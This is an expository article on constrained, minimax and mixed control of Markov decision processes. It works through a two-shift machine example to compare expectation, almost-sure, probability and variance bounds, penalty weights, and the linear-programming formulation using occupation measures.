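# Constrained, minimax and mixed control of Markov decision processes

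## Markov decision processes and a two-shift example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decisions with random outcomes. At each step a decision maker observes the state of a system and picks an action. The action incurs a cost, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Operations researchers developed the theory in the 1950s to solve practical problems, especially inventory problems. Kallenberg, in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, treats Richard Bellman's 1957 book as the starting point, but notes that Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games already contained a standard solution method, though people recognised this only later. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Introduction*, list sequential stochastic optimization and discrete-time stochastic control among the subject's other names.

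The usual way to solve an MDP is to minimise the expected total cost. However, a plan that saves a little on most days but loses a fortune on one day in a thousand may still have the lowest expected cost. Constrained control addresses this by minimising one expected cost while keeping others within bounds. Minimax control minimises the largest total cost that can occur with non-zero probability. Mixed control minimises expected cost, but only among plans whose largest possible cost stays below a bound. The underlying model is the same in every case, and a machine that runs for two shifts is enough to show how the solutions differ.

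### States, actions, costs and totals

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) for moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and a cost c(s, a, s′) for that move. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) adds the planning horizon, the period over which decisions are made. It maximises rewards, as most textbooks do, and treats a cost as a negative reward, so changing the sign converts one convention to the other. The state must contain enough information that, given the action, the probabilities of what comes next don't depend on anything else about the past.

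In the example, an operator sets a machine to run slow or fast before each of two shifts. Running slow costs 3 in lost output and never breaks the machine. Running fast loses no output, but with probability 0.1 the machine breaks during the shift, which costs 10. Mechanics restore the machine after every shift, whether or not it broke down, so it does not age and the problem has only one state, "ready to run". This simplifies the failure models that Kallenberg describes, in which the state is the age of a component, each age has its own probability of failure, and, under natural assumptions, the best plan is to replace the component once it passes a certain age.

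The costs therefore attach to transitions. When the operator chooses fast, two transitions lead from "ready" back to "ready", one with probability 0.9 and cost 0, the other with probability 0.1 and cost 10. Puterman and Chan point out that several random events may happen between two decisions and that the transition probability represents only the net change of state. Here there is no net change, so an operator who looks only at the state before the second shift cannot tell whether the first shift cost 10.

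A run of the process produces a sequence of costs c₁, c₂, c₃, …, and there are three common ways to turn it into a single number.

- The finite-horizon total is the expected value of c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T, for a fixed number of steps T. The machine has T = 2.
- The discounted total is the expected value of c₁ + βc₂ + β²c₃ + …, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1 (and is strictly less than 1). If no single cost exceeds M, the total cannot exceed M/(1 − β), so it stays finite even though the process never ends.
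- The long-run average is the limit, as T grows, of the expected total over T steps divided by T.

If the machine ran forever, running it fast every time would cost 1 per shift on average and 1/(1 − β) in discounted total, which is 10 when β = 0.9. Running it slow every time would cost 3 per shift, or 30 discounted. Puterman and Chan show that the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total of a process that stops with probability 1 − β after each step, regardless of the decisions, so discounting can represent random stopping rather than interest or impatience.

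With finitely many states, the limit that defines the long-run average exists for every policy that acts on the present state alone, but it can fail to exist for policies that use the past. Kallenberg distinguishes four versions of the definition, which may disagree when the limit does not exist. The long-run average also gives no weight to anything that happens in a finite number of steps. A single loss of a million, divided by T, shrinks to zero as T grows, so the average is a poor criterion for anyone worried about a disaster that happens once.

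A decision maker who compares policies only by expected total cost is risk-neutral. Puterman and Chan give the example of a choice between a certain $100 and an even chance of $200 or nothing, where a risk-neutral person has no preference. They add that most of the literature on MDPs assumes risk neutrality.

### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses only the present state, so for the machine it must treat both shifts alike. A Markov policy may also use the time, so "fast in the first shift, slow in the second" is Markov but not stationary. A history-dependent policy may use anything that has happened so far, as in "fast in the first shift, then slow only after a breakdown". Policies can also be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or randomised, where the action may be chosen at random, for example by tossing a coin before each shift to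 set the speed.

The definition of history depends on the model. Puterman and Chan define it as the past states and actions, leaving out past rewards because the states and actions determine them. In the machine example, the history must also include the costs, because "ready, fast, ready" describes both a clean shift and one with a breakdown. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) likewise lets policies depend on past states, actions and rewards.

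The simpler classes have practical advantages. Puterman and Chan note that the storage a general history-dependent policy needs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Randomised policies can be awkward to explain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the example of medical treatment, where a doctor would have to explain why a random number generator made part of the decision. A risk-neutral decision maker without constraints can avoid both problems, because they need neither memory nor randomisation.

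### The Bellman equation

Let V(s) be the lowest expected discounted total that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, here in terms of costs:

V(s) = minₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ c(s, a, s′) + β V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The bracket adds the immediate cost to the discounted cost of continuing optimally from the next state, and the best action is the one with the smallest average total. If the cost of a transition is itself random, its mean replaces c.

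With a finite horizon, one solves the equation backwards from the end, where the remaining cost is zero. The machine example has no discounting (β = 1). With one shift left, fast costs 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average and slow costs 3, so the operator should choose fast and V = 1. With two shifts left, fast costs 1 + 1 = 2 and slow costs 3 + 1 = 4, so the expected-cost optimum is to run fast in both shifts, at an expected total of 2. The best action is the same in both shifts here, but finite-horizon policies generally change as the end approaches. For example, an overhaul that recovers its cost over fifty shifts is not worth buying when only one shift remains.

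When the horizon is infinite, the problem ahead from a given state is the same every day, so the choice of action need not depend on the day. With finitely many states and actions and a discounted total, a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément calls this the fundamental theorem of MDPs. The proof takes three steps.

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation turns any guess at V into a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most δ in every state, the new guesses differ by at most βδ, because averaging over next states and taking the minimum cannot enlarge the difference, and discounting multiplies it by β. An operation of this kind is called a contraction, and it leaves exactly one V unchanged. Repeating it from any starting guess converges to that V, and each repetition multiplies the error by at most β. This procedure is value iteration,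 the method in Shapley's paper.

Because there are finitely many actions, at least one attains the minimum in the equation for V in each state, and we choose one such action. Randomizing between actions gives a weighted average of their values, which is never smaller than the smallest value, so it can't do better than the chosen action. The policy that always takes the chosen action in each state is deterministic and stationary. Its expected cost satisfies the equation for V with the minimum replaced by the chosen action's value. V also satisfies this new equation, which has only one solution, so the policy's expected cost equals V.

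A policy that uses the past can do no better. After any history that ends in state s, however the policy chooses the next action, the expected cost of one step plus β times V at the next state is at least V(s), because V(s) is the minimum over all choices. Repeating the argument shows that the expected discounted cost of n steps plus βⁿ times V at the end is also at least V(s). The last term vanishes as n grows, so the history-dependent policy costs at least V(s) in total.

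Grand-Clément warns against overinterpreting the result, which shows only that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and stationary. When two actions tie, randomised and history-dependent policies can be just as good. The result also covers only a single expected cost without constraints. A bound on a second expected cost can make randomisation necessary, and a bound on the worst case can make history dependence necessary.

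### Three policies for the machine

Each of the three policies below is best for some purpose.

| Policy | Possible total costs (probability) | Expected total | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 (0.81), 10 (0.18), 20 (0.01) | 2 | 20 |
| Fast, then slow only after a breakdown | 0 (0.81), 10 (0.09), 13 (0.10) | 2.2 | 13 |
| Always slow | 6 (1) | 6 | 6 |

Under "always fast" each shift costs 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, so the expected total is 1 + 1 = 2. The worst total, from two breakdowns, is 10 + 10 = 20. "Always slow" always costs 3 + 3 = 6. The policy with memory costs 1 on average in the first shift. In the second it runs fast with probability 0.9, at an average cost of 1, and slow with probability 0.1, at a cost of 3, so the expected total is 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.2. Its worst total is 10 + 3 = 13, from a breakdown in the first shift followed by a slow second shift. If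 the first shift is clean, the total is at most 10.

The operator could also plan one fast and one slow shift in advance. The worst total is again 13, but the expected total rises to 1 + 3 = 4. Remembering the first shift lowers the expected total by 1.8, because the operator gives up output only when a first breakdown, which has a one in ten chance, would make a second ruinous.

A theorem of Derman and Strauch, which Kallenberg reports, explains why memory helps with the worst total but not with the expected total. For any policy and starting state, there is a Markov policy that gives each state-action pair the same probability at each time. Expected total cost is a sum over those pairs, so it is the same for both policies. The Markov counterpart of the policy with memory runs the machine fast in the first shift, then chooses at random in the second, fast with probability 0.9 and slow with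 probability 0.1. Its expected total is also 2.2. But the random choice doesn't depend on what happened in the first shift, so the machine can break, be run fast again and break a second time. That happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the total is then 20.

The policy that minimises expected cost, always fast, also has the largest possible loss in the table, and no policy can lose more than 20 in two shifts. The Bellman calculation is correct, but it uses only the mean cost of a fast shift, 1, and not the figure of 20. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, examine the common simplification of replacing a cost or reward that depends on the transition with its average. This preserves the expected total but changes its distribution. In the machine example, "always fast" would then cost exactly 2 every time, so its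 worst case would also be computed as 2.

Their remedy is to enlarge the state to include the last transition and its cost. For the machine, "ready" would split into "ready after a clean shift" and "ready after a breakdown". In this larger model, the rule "slow only after a breakdown" is a Markov policy because the present state shows whether a breakdown has just occurred.

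## Choosing what to bound

"Always fast" has the lowest expected cost of any policy for the machine, but it can still break the machine twice in two shifts. A designer who objects to this can bound the expected number of breakdowns, forbid any run with two breakdowns, or bound the probability of such a run. A policy that satisfies one of these constraints can violate another.

### Four kinds of bound

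Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, lists four versions of the constrained problem. All of them minimise the expected value of one cost, R, and use a number d to limit a second cost, S. Both are totals over a whole run, so both depend on chance. For the machine, let R be the lost output, 3 for each slow shift, and let S be the number of breakdowns. The charge of 10 per breakdown drops out of R, because S now keeps track of breakdowns separately. The four bounds are:

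- expectation: E[S] ≤ d
- almost sure: S ≤ d with probability 1
- probability: P[S ≤ d] ≥ α, for a chosen α between 0 and 1
- variance: Var[S] ≤ d

The expectation bound guarantees very little about a single run. It limits the average over many runs, so some runs may go far over d as long as others stay below it. If S cannot be negative, Markov's inequality limits the probability that S reaches a value k to at most d/k. With d = 0.19, the chance of two breakdowns is therefore at most 0.095. This is a weak guarantee, since even "always fast" has only a 0.01 chance of two breakdowns.

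The almost-sure bound covers every run that can occur with non-zero probability, so the operator can rely on it today, not only on average over a year. When S is the same cost as R, the almost-sure bound gives the mixed problem.

Such a policy may not exist, however. If running slow also broke the machine once in a thousand shifts, no policy could guarantee zero breakdowns. Piunovskiy suggests that this is why researchers have studied the almost-sure bound less than the expectation bound. A resource budget is easier to guarantee, because the decision maker usually knows how much each action will use. In Piunovskiy's example, the operator of a queue can pay extra for faster service, up to a fixed total. The operator knows the price of each step in advance, so they can always stop before exceeding the total.

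The probability bound requires a run's total S to stay within d with probability at least α. It does not limit how far the total exceeds d in the other runs. Setting α = 1 gives the almost-sure bound, P[S ≤ d] = 1. A problem with no solution at α = 1 can have one when α is slightly lower. For example, if slow shifts break the machine once in a thousand, "always slow" gets through both shifts without a breakdown with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. The requirement "no breakdowns" then has a solution for α = 0.998 but none for α = 1.

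The variance bound keeps S close to its mean in most runs, but it doesn't limit the mean. A machine that is certain to break in every shift has a variance of zero. Variance also penalizes unusually good runs. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) compared policies on a grid with dangerous cells and goal cells. A policy that headed for the dangerous cells as fast as possible had no higher variance of return than one that headed for the goals as fast as possible.

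Piunovskiy also notes that the first three bounds all limit expectations, since P[S ≤ d] is the expected value of a variable that equals 1 when S ≤ d and 0 otherwise, while the variance, E[S²] − (E[S])², contains the square of an expectation. If a policy chooses between two plans by tossing a fair coin, its expected cost is the average of their expected costs, but its variance can be higher than either plan's. For example, a plan that always costs 0 and a plan that always costs 10 both have zero variance, but a fair toss between them has a variance of 25. Two plans that each satisfy a variance bound can therefore violate it when mixed.

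The choice of S matters as much as the choice of bound. Geibel and Wysotzki's main example is a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller tries to keep the outflow at a target rate, and R is the squared deviation from that target. Holding the outflow exactly at the target makes R zero in every run, so its mean, variance and worst value are all minimal. But the inflow varies at random, so the tank can still overflow or run low, and no criterion based only on R accounts for this.

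*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of constraint used when programs learn a policy from experience. Some limit the cost of each step instead of the total, as with a speed limit that changes along a road. The almost-sure forms usually give more safety and worse performance than the averaged forms. Even so, the survey lists more than twenty algorithms for the expected total and only two for the almost-sure total. Wachi and colleagues say the expected total is popular partly because it has the same structure as the objective, so a weighted sum of the two is again an ordinary MDP objective. This makes the expected total convenient to compute, but doesn't show that the average is what people care about.

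### Equal averages, different tails

Suppose a manager allows an average of 0.19 breakdowns per run of two shifts. Each fast shift adds 0.1 to the expected number of breakdowns, so the operator can run at most 1.9 fast shifts on average. Running the remaining 0.1 of a shift slow reduces expected output by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Any policy that averages 1.9 fast shifts is optimal. Here are three of the many such policies, all of which run the machine fast in the first shift.

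| Second shift | Expected lost output | Expected breakdowns | Chance of at least one | Chance of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow only after a breakdown | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Fast with probability 0.9, whatever happened | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.181 | 0.009 |
| Fast after a breakdown; after a clean shift, fast with probability 8/9 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The first two rows show the policy with memory and its Markov counterpart. Both run the machine slow in 10% of second shifts. The policy with memory does so only after a breakdown, when a second breakdown is possible. The Markov policy chooses by coin, and nine in ten of its slow shifts follow a clean first shift, when running slow can no longer prevent a double breakdown. The policy in the last row runs slow only after a clean first shift, so it is as likely as "always fast" to break the machine twice.

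The policy with memory has the highest chance of at least one breakdown, so it is not safer in every respect. The expected number of breakdowns equals the chance of at least one plus the chance of two, and when that sum is fixed at 0.19, lowering one part raises the other. The policy with memory is the better choice if the factory can withstand one breakdown but not two. If a single breakdown could kill someone, the last policy is the best of the three. When only the average number of breakdowns is bounded, the choice among these policies depends on which solution the solver happens to return.

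The other bounds do determine which policy is best. Requiring at most one breakdown almost surely rules out the coin, and of the remaining policies, the one with memory loses the least output, 0.3. Requiring at most one breakdown with probability 0.991 allows the coin, but the operator now loses less output by running fast after every clean shift and tossing the coin only after a breakdown. This still gives two breakdowns with probability 0.009, but it loses only 0.1 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.03 in output, a tenth as much.

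### The probability of a catastrophe as an expected cost

Some events, such as an explosion at a chemical plant, end the process. Geibel and Wysotzki call the states that follow such events error states, and define the risk of a policy as the probability of ever entering one. A limit on this risk bounds a probability, but it can easily be rewritten as a bound on an expectation.

Let F be the set of catastrophic states, and suppose that the process can never leave F. Charge 1 for every transition from a state outside F to a state inside it, and 0 for every other transition. A run that starts outside F can pay this charge at most once, because it never comes out to enter again. Its total charge N is therefore 1 if the run ever enters F and 0 if it does not. The expected value of N is

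E[N] = 1 × P(N = 1) + 0 × P(N = 0) = P(the run ever enters F).

Geibel and Wysotzki place the charge one step later, on a move from the error state to an extra dummy state, so a run that starts in an error state also gets the correct value of 1.

N is a sum of costs on single transitions, like an ordinary MDP cost. To keep the probability of catastrophe below δ, the decision maker can therefore impose E[N] ≤ δ, which is an expectation bound with S = N and d = δ. Every method for expectation bounds then applies.

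The argument requires a state that shows whether the catastrophe has happened. For the machine, this means replacing the single state with three: no breakdowns so far, one breakdown, and two breakdowns, which is absorbing. The charge of 1 applies on entry to the last state. Its expected value is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 under "always fast", 0.009 under the coin and 0 under the policy with memory, so a limit of 0.005 rules out the first two. An expectation bound can therefore distinguish the coin from the policy with memory, as long as it applies to the right quantity. The same method works for other probability bounds if the state records how much of S has accumulated.

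The identity holds only without discounting. With a discount factor β below 1, a catastrophe in the distant future adds almost nothing to the total, so the discounted charge understates the risk, as Geibel and Wysotzki point out. Suppose a process runs until a catastrophe, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening at each step. The probability of eventual catastrophe is 1, but with β = 0.99 the expected discounted charge is 0.001/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 0.09. This is the probability of catastrophe before a random stop that comes after 100 steps on average, which may be sensible to limit but is far below the lifetime risk.

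The example also shows that a limit on the risk needs a time period. Over an infinite horizon, any policy that takes the same small chance at every step violates every limit below 1. Over 1,000 steps, the risk in the example is about 63%.

If the process can leave the dangerous states and return, a cost of 1 per visit makes the expected total cost equal to the expected number of visits. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one visit, so a limit on it also limits the probability, but may be too strict. Wachi and colleagues describe this as a conservative approximation, which control researchers use because the probability is hard to handle directly. The approximation is close for the coin policy, which has 0.19 expected breakdowns and a 0.181 chance of at least one. It is poor when visits come in clusters. If a vehicle that leaves the road typically spends fifty steps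 off it, the expected number of visits is about fifty times the probability of leaving the road at all.

### A limit or a price

A decision maker can penalise S instead of limiting it, by minimising E[R] + λE[S] with a fixed weight λ. For the machine, a fast shift adds 0.1λ to this sum and a slow shift adds 3. If λ is below 30, the best policy is to run every shift fast, with 0.2 expected breakdowns. If λ is above 30, the best policy is to run every shift slow, with no breakdowns and a loss of 6 in output. A manager who wants 0.19 expected breakdowns and gradually raises λ will see the number jump from 0.2 to 0 as λ passes 30.

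At λ = 30 the two speeds tie, so every policy has a penalised cost of 6, including "always fast", which exceeds the manager's limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that the solution of the constrained problem minimises the penalised cost at the ideal weight, but usually so do many other policies, which need not satisfy the constraint. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove that no reward that depends only on the state and action, and stays the same over time, can express the goals of a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

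These results bear on the reward hypothesis, computer scientist Richard Sutton's conjecture that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. The manager's limit of 0.19 is a simple goal that no single fixed penalty per breakdown can enforce.

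In the machine example, a weight of 30 at least makes the right policy one of the best, but in some problems no weight does even that. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on training neural networks, gives the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. The penalised function cos x + c sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an end. For c < 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x = 1 and the constraint fails. For c > 1 it is at 0, where sin x = 0 and the constraint holds, but cos x is as large as possible. Expected costs in an MDP avoid this problem if the policy may randomise, because choosing at random between two policies can achieve any weighted average of their expected costs. The problem can return if the policy must be deterministic.

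Penalty weights are also hard to set, because a weight's effect depends on the scale of both costs, whereas a limit is stated in the units of S. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between about 50% and 54%, the six largest gave 75% or more, and none hit the 70% target. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable weight. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes and reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the closest fixed weight.

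Their other objection, which seems the most important for safety, is about accountability. A stated limit is a claim that an outsider can check, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much, but it can look like routine tuning. Geibel and Wysotzki had made a similar complaint twenty years earlier about giving catastrophes a large negative reward. The resulting policy generally avoids them, but nobody knows how much risk remains.

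A very large penalty can enforce a rule that something must never happen. In the three-state model of the machine, suppose a second breakdown costs K. After a first breakdown, running fast costs 0.1K on average and running slow costs 3, so the operator slows down if K is above 30. But if a fast shift broke the machine with probability 0.0001, K would have to exceed 30,000. Rarer catastrophes need larger penalties, and their probabilities are often the least certain numbers in the model. Piunovskiy avoids having to guess the penalty by giving every run that exceeds d an infinite cost, which is equivalent to the almost-sure bound. If every policy has some chance of exceeding d, all of them have infinite cost and the method cannot rank them.

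Still, the manager's limit of 0.19 may be a bad idea. If a breakdown costs 10 to repair and does no other harm, "always fast" costs 2 per run in total and any policy that only just meets the limit costs 2.2. To meet the limit, the operator gives up 0.3 in output to avoid 0.01 breakdowns, which saves only 0.1 in repairs. This amounts to pricing a breakdown at 30, although nobody chose that figure. A limit also rules out 0.191 breakdowns per run however much output that would gain, and it can leave the operator with no feasible policy.

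Whether to use a penalty or a constraint depends on whether people know a price or a level. A repair bill is a price, so the operator should add it to the cost. A legal limit on emissions is a level and should be a constraint, because no price will reliably reproduce it. Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend penalties for soft preferences and for proxy measures without a clear threshold, where the problem doesn't justify a precise cutoff.

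### Which criterion for which requirement

The table also lists two criteria between the average and the worst case. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, and the risk-sensitive criterion uses an exponential to give large total costs extra weight.

| Requirement | Criterion | Example for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A budget that has to hold on average over many runs | Expectation bound, E[S] ≤ d | At most 0.19 breakdowns per run on average |
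| A small tolerable risk of an event that ends the process | Expectation bound on a charge of 1 at first entry | Two breakdowns in at most one run in 200 |
| A total that may exceed its limit only rarely | Probability bound, P[S ≤ d] ≥ α | A total cost of at most 13 in 99.5% of runs |
| A total that must never exceed its limit | Almost-sure bound | Never two breakdowns |
| A limit on every single step | Almost-sure bound at each step | No shift that costs more than 3 |
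| The lowest expected cost with a guaranteed cap on that same cost | Mixed criterion | The lowest expected total that cannot exceed 13 |
| The smallest possible worst outcome, with no limit set in advance | Minimax | Always slow, for a total of 6 |
| Bad runs that are not too bad on average | CVaR | A limit on the average cost of the worst 1% of runs |
| Extra weight on large totals, with no sharp limit | Risk-sensitive criterion | A total of 20 counts for more than twice a total of 10 |
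| Predictability, whatever the level | Variance bound | A similar number of breakdowns in every run |
| A trade-off at a known price | Penalty weight | 10 for each breakdown |

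## Bounds on expected cost: the linear programme

A bound on expected cost still leaves infinitely many policies to compare, because a policy can randomise between actions with any probability between 0 and 1. The Bellman equation can't find the best one directly, because it handles one cost and the constrained problem has at least two. The standard method describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The objective and the bounded costs are weighted sums of these frequencies, so finding the best policy becomes a linear programme, which is the problem of minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities.

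### Counting state-action pairs

Let μ(s) be the probability that the process starts in state s. The occupation measure of a policy assigns to each state-action pair the expected discounted number of times it occurs:

x(s, a) = Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), for t = 1, 2, 3, …

Discounting is equivalent to stopping with probability 1 − β after each step, so x(s, a) is also the expected undiscounted number of times the pair (s, a) occurs before stopping. The sum of x(s, a) over the actions, written x(s), is the expected discounted number of visits to s.

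These numbers cannot be arbitrary, because a process can only visit a state by starting there or by moving there. The chance of being in state s′ at time t + 1 is the sum, over all pairs (s, a), of the chance of that pair at time t multiplied by p(s′ | s, a). Multiplying by βᵗ, summing over t and adding the chance of starting in s′ gives one flow equation for each state:

x(s′) = μ(s′) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

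The sum runs over all states s and actions a. Adding up the equations for all s′ gives N = 1 + βN, where N is the total number of visits. So N = 1/(1 − β) under every policy, and the policy affects only how this total is divided among states and actions.

Suppose the machine runs forever with β = 0.9, in the enlarged model with the states "ready after a clean shift" and "ready after a breakdown". The process starts in the first state, and the operator runs slow only after a breakdown. Let u and v be the expected discounted visits to the two states. Breakdowns happen only in fast shifts, which the operator runs only in the first state, so v = 0.9 × 0.1 × u = 0.09u. Since u + v = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, u is about 9.17 and v about 0.83. Expected discounted lost output is then 3 × 0.83, or about 2.5, and expected discounted breakdowns are 0.1 × 9.17, or about 0.92.

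### From a solution back to a policy

Every policy satisfies the flow equations, including policies that use the past, because the derivation assumed nothing about how the policy chooses its actions. The converse is what makes the method work. Take any non-negative numbers x(s, a) that satisfy the equations, and define a stationary policy by normalising over actions:

φ(a | s) = x(s, a) / x(s)

If x(s) = 0, the policy never visits s and any action will do. Replacing x(s, a) by φ(a | s) x(s) in the flow equations gives a system of equations for the visits x(s) alone, which the true visits under φ also satisfy. The difference between any two solutions of this system satisfies it without the term μ. Moving this difference through the transition probabilities cannot increase the sum of its absolute values, and β then shrinks that sum, so the sum must be zero. The system therefore has only one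 solution, and φ has occupation measure x.

The flow equations, together with x(s, a) ≥ 0, thus describe exactly the occupation measures that policies can achieve. It also follows that for every policy, even one that depends on the whole history, some stationary policy has the same occupation measure. The theorem of Derman and Strauch guarantees only a Markov policy, which may change with time. However, the stationary policy matches only the discounted totals, not the probabilities at each time.

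Each occurrence of a pair (s, a) contributes c(s, a) to the expected cost, so the expected discounted total is Σ c(s, a) x(s, a). If the cost depends on the next state, c(s, a) is its average over next states. Two policies with the same occupation measure therefore have the same expected total for every reward function, as Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum point out in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*. The policies can still differ in quantities that are not expected totals, such as the chance of two breakdowns.

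### The programme

Suppose the decision maker wants to minimise the expected total of a cost c₀ while the expected totals of M other costs c₁, …, c_M stay within bounds d₁, …, d_M. The constrained MDP is then this linear programme in the unknowns x(s, a):

minimise Σ c₀(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

- x(s′) = μ(s′) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′
- Σ cₖ(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ dₖ for k = 1, …, M
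- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair

A solver returns the numbers x(s, a), and normalising them gives an optimal stationary policy. A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 3 bounds has 10,000 unknowns, 1,000 equations and 3 inequalities besides the sign conditions. Each new bound on an expected cost adds one inequality and changes nothing else. The solver also returns a dual variable for each equation and bound, and the Lagrangian method uses these variables.

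The starting probabilities μ matter more here than in an unconstrained problem, where one stationary policy is best from every starting state. With constraints, a policy can offset high costs from one starting state with low costs from another, so changing μ can change which policy is best. A decision maker who reconsiders the plan partway through may therefore find that it is no longer the best one.

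### At most 0.15 breakdowns

The two-shift machine has a finite horizon and no discounting, but the programme still applies once the state includes the time. Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities of running fast in the first and second shifts. The flow equations then only require that the operator choose one speed in each shift, so the probabilities of running slow are 1 − f₁ and 1 − f₂. If the manager allows 0.15 breakdowns per run on average, the programme is:

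minimise 3(1 − f₁) + 3(1 − f₂), subject to 0.1f₁ + 0.1f₂ ≤ 0.15, with f₁ and f₂ between 0 and 1.

The bound allows 1.5 fast shifts on average, which leaves half a slow shift and an expected loss of 1.5. Running fast in one shift and tossing a fair coin to choose the speed in the other achieves this, whichever shift gets the coin toss.

| Policy | Expected lost output | Expected breakdowns | Within 0.15? |
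|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| Fast, then slow only after a breakdown | 0.3 | 0.19 | No |
| Fast, then a fair coin | 1.5 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Fast, then slow only after a clean shift | 2.7 | 0.11 | Yes |
| One fast shift and one slow, planned in advance | 3 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The best deterministic Markov policy loses 3, twice the optimum. A deterministic policy with memory can reduce the loss to 2.7, because the operator can use the outcome of the first shift as a crude substitute for a coin toss. But the two outcomes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the bound requires a probability of one half. The resulting policy is also strange, because it runs slow after a clean shift and fast after a breakdown. The chance of two breakdowns in one run is therefore 0.01, the same as under "always fast".

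Under the fair coin, the machine breaks down twice with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. If the manager wants to rule this out as well, the second shift needs two states, one for each outcome of the first, and the programme needs another inequality requiring the expected number of double breakdowns to be at most zero. Under the new optimum, the operator always runs the machine slow after a breakdown, and does so with probability 4/9 after a first shift without one. The operator therefore runs it slow in 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5 of second shifts, as before, so the expected loss is still 1.5. Preventing double breakdowns does not raise the expected loss here, but the manager has to include the constraint explicitly.

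### Where the programme came from

Alan Manne's 1960 paper *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* used an inventory problem to show that a linear programme can solve a sequential decision problem. His unknowns xᵢⱼ were the long-run probabilities of being in state i and taking decision j, which form the occupation measure for an average-cost problem. Manne was cautious about whether the method would take less computing time than Bellman's, but thought the link between the two fields interesting either way. F. d'Epenoux worked out a linear programme for discounted problems in the same period.

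Cyrus Derman's *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* (1962) dealt with several control problems in two steps. It first showed that some optimal rule lies in a small class of rules, then used linear programming to find the best rule in that class. The average-cost problem was still difficult when the process could settle into different parts of the state space. In 1979 *Linear Programming and Markov Decision Chains*, by Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg, showed that a single linear programme solves this case too, and analysed how the programme's feasible solutions relate to stationary policies.

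The linear programme has an advantage over Bellman's equation when there are constraints. With a single cost and no constraints, it is a second way to solve problems that Bellman's equation could already solve. *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes* (Borkar, 1988) treats policies as points in a convex set and a cost as a linear function on that set, so that a constraint cuts part of the set away. It recovers the classical results on optimal stationary policies without starting from the Bellman equation. Borkar wrote that his main reason for the work was the hope of solving problems with several criteria or constraints.

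The same view covers objectives that are not weighted sums. Borkar notes that an optimal stationary policy, possibly randomised, exists for any continuous function of several expected costs, such as the largest of them. He also suggests choosing the cost-optimal policy with the smallest variance, by which he means the variance of the cost of a single step drawn at random from the occupation measure. The variance of a run's total cost is different because it depends on how costs at different times are correlated, which the occupation measure does not record.

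Eitan Altman extended the theory to infinitely many states, for discounted costs in *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) and for total costs in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1996). His 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, became the standard reference. Some recent papers credit it with introducing constrained MDPs, though Borkar had treated them eleven years earlier.

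### How many coins a policy needs

In the 0.15 problem, the possible pairs (f₁, f₂) form a square whose four corners are the four deterministic Markov policies. The bound cuts off the corner where both shifts are fast. This creates two new corners, (1, ½) and (½, 1), where the operator tosses a coin before only one of the shifts. Every point on the edge between them is also optimal, including (¾, ¾), where the operator tosses a coin before each shift. But a linear programme with a bounded feasible set always has an optimal solution at a corner, so it is enough to toss a coin before one shift.

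The general argument counts positive unknowns. If a solution has more of them than there are equations and active bounds (bounds that hold with equality), those unknowns can be changed slightly in some direction, and equally in the opposite direction, without breaking any of the conditions. The solution is then halfway between two others, so it is not a corner. A corner therefore has at most as many positive unknowns as there are states, plus M. Each visited state needs at least one positive unknown, because the policy must do something there, and states that the policy never visits are not counted. This leaves at most M other positive unknowns.

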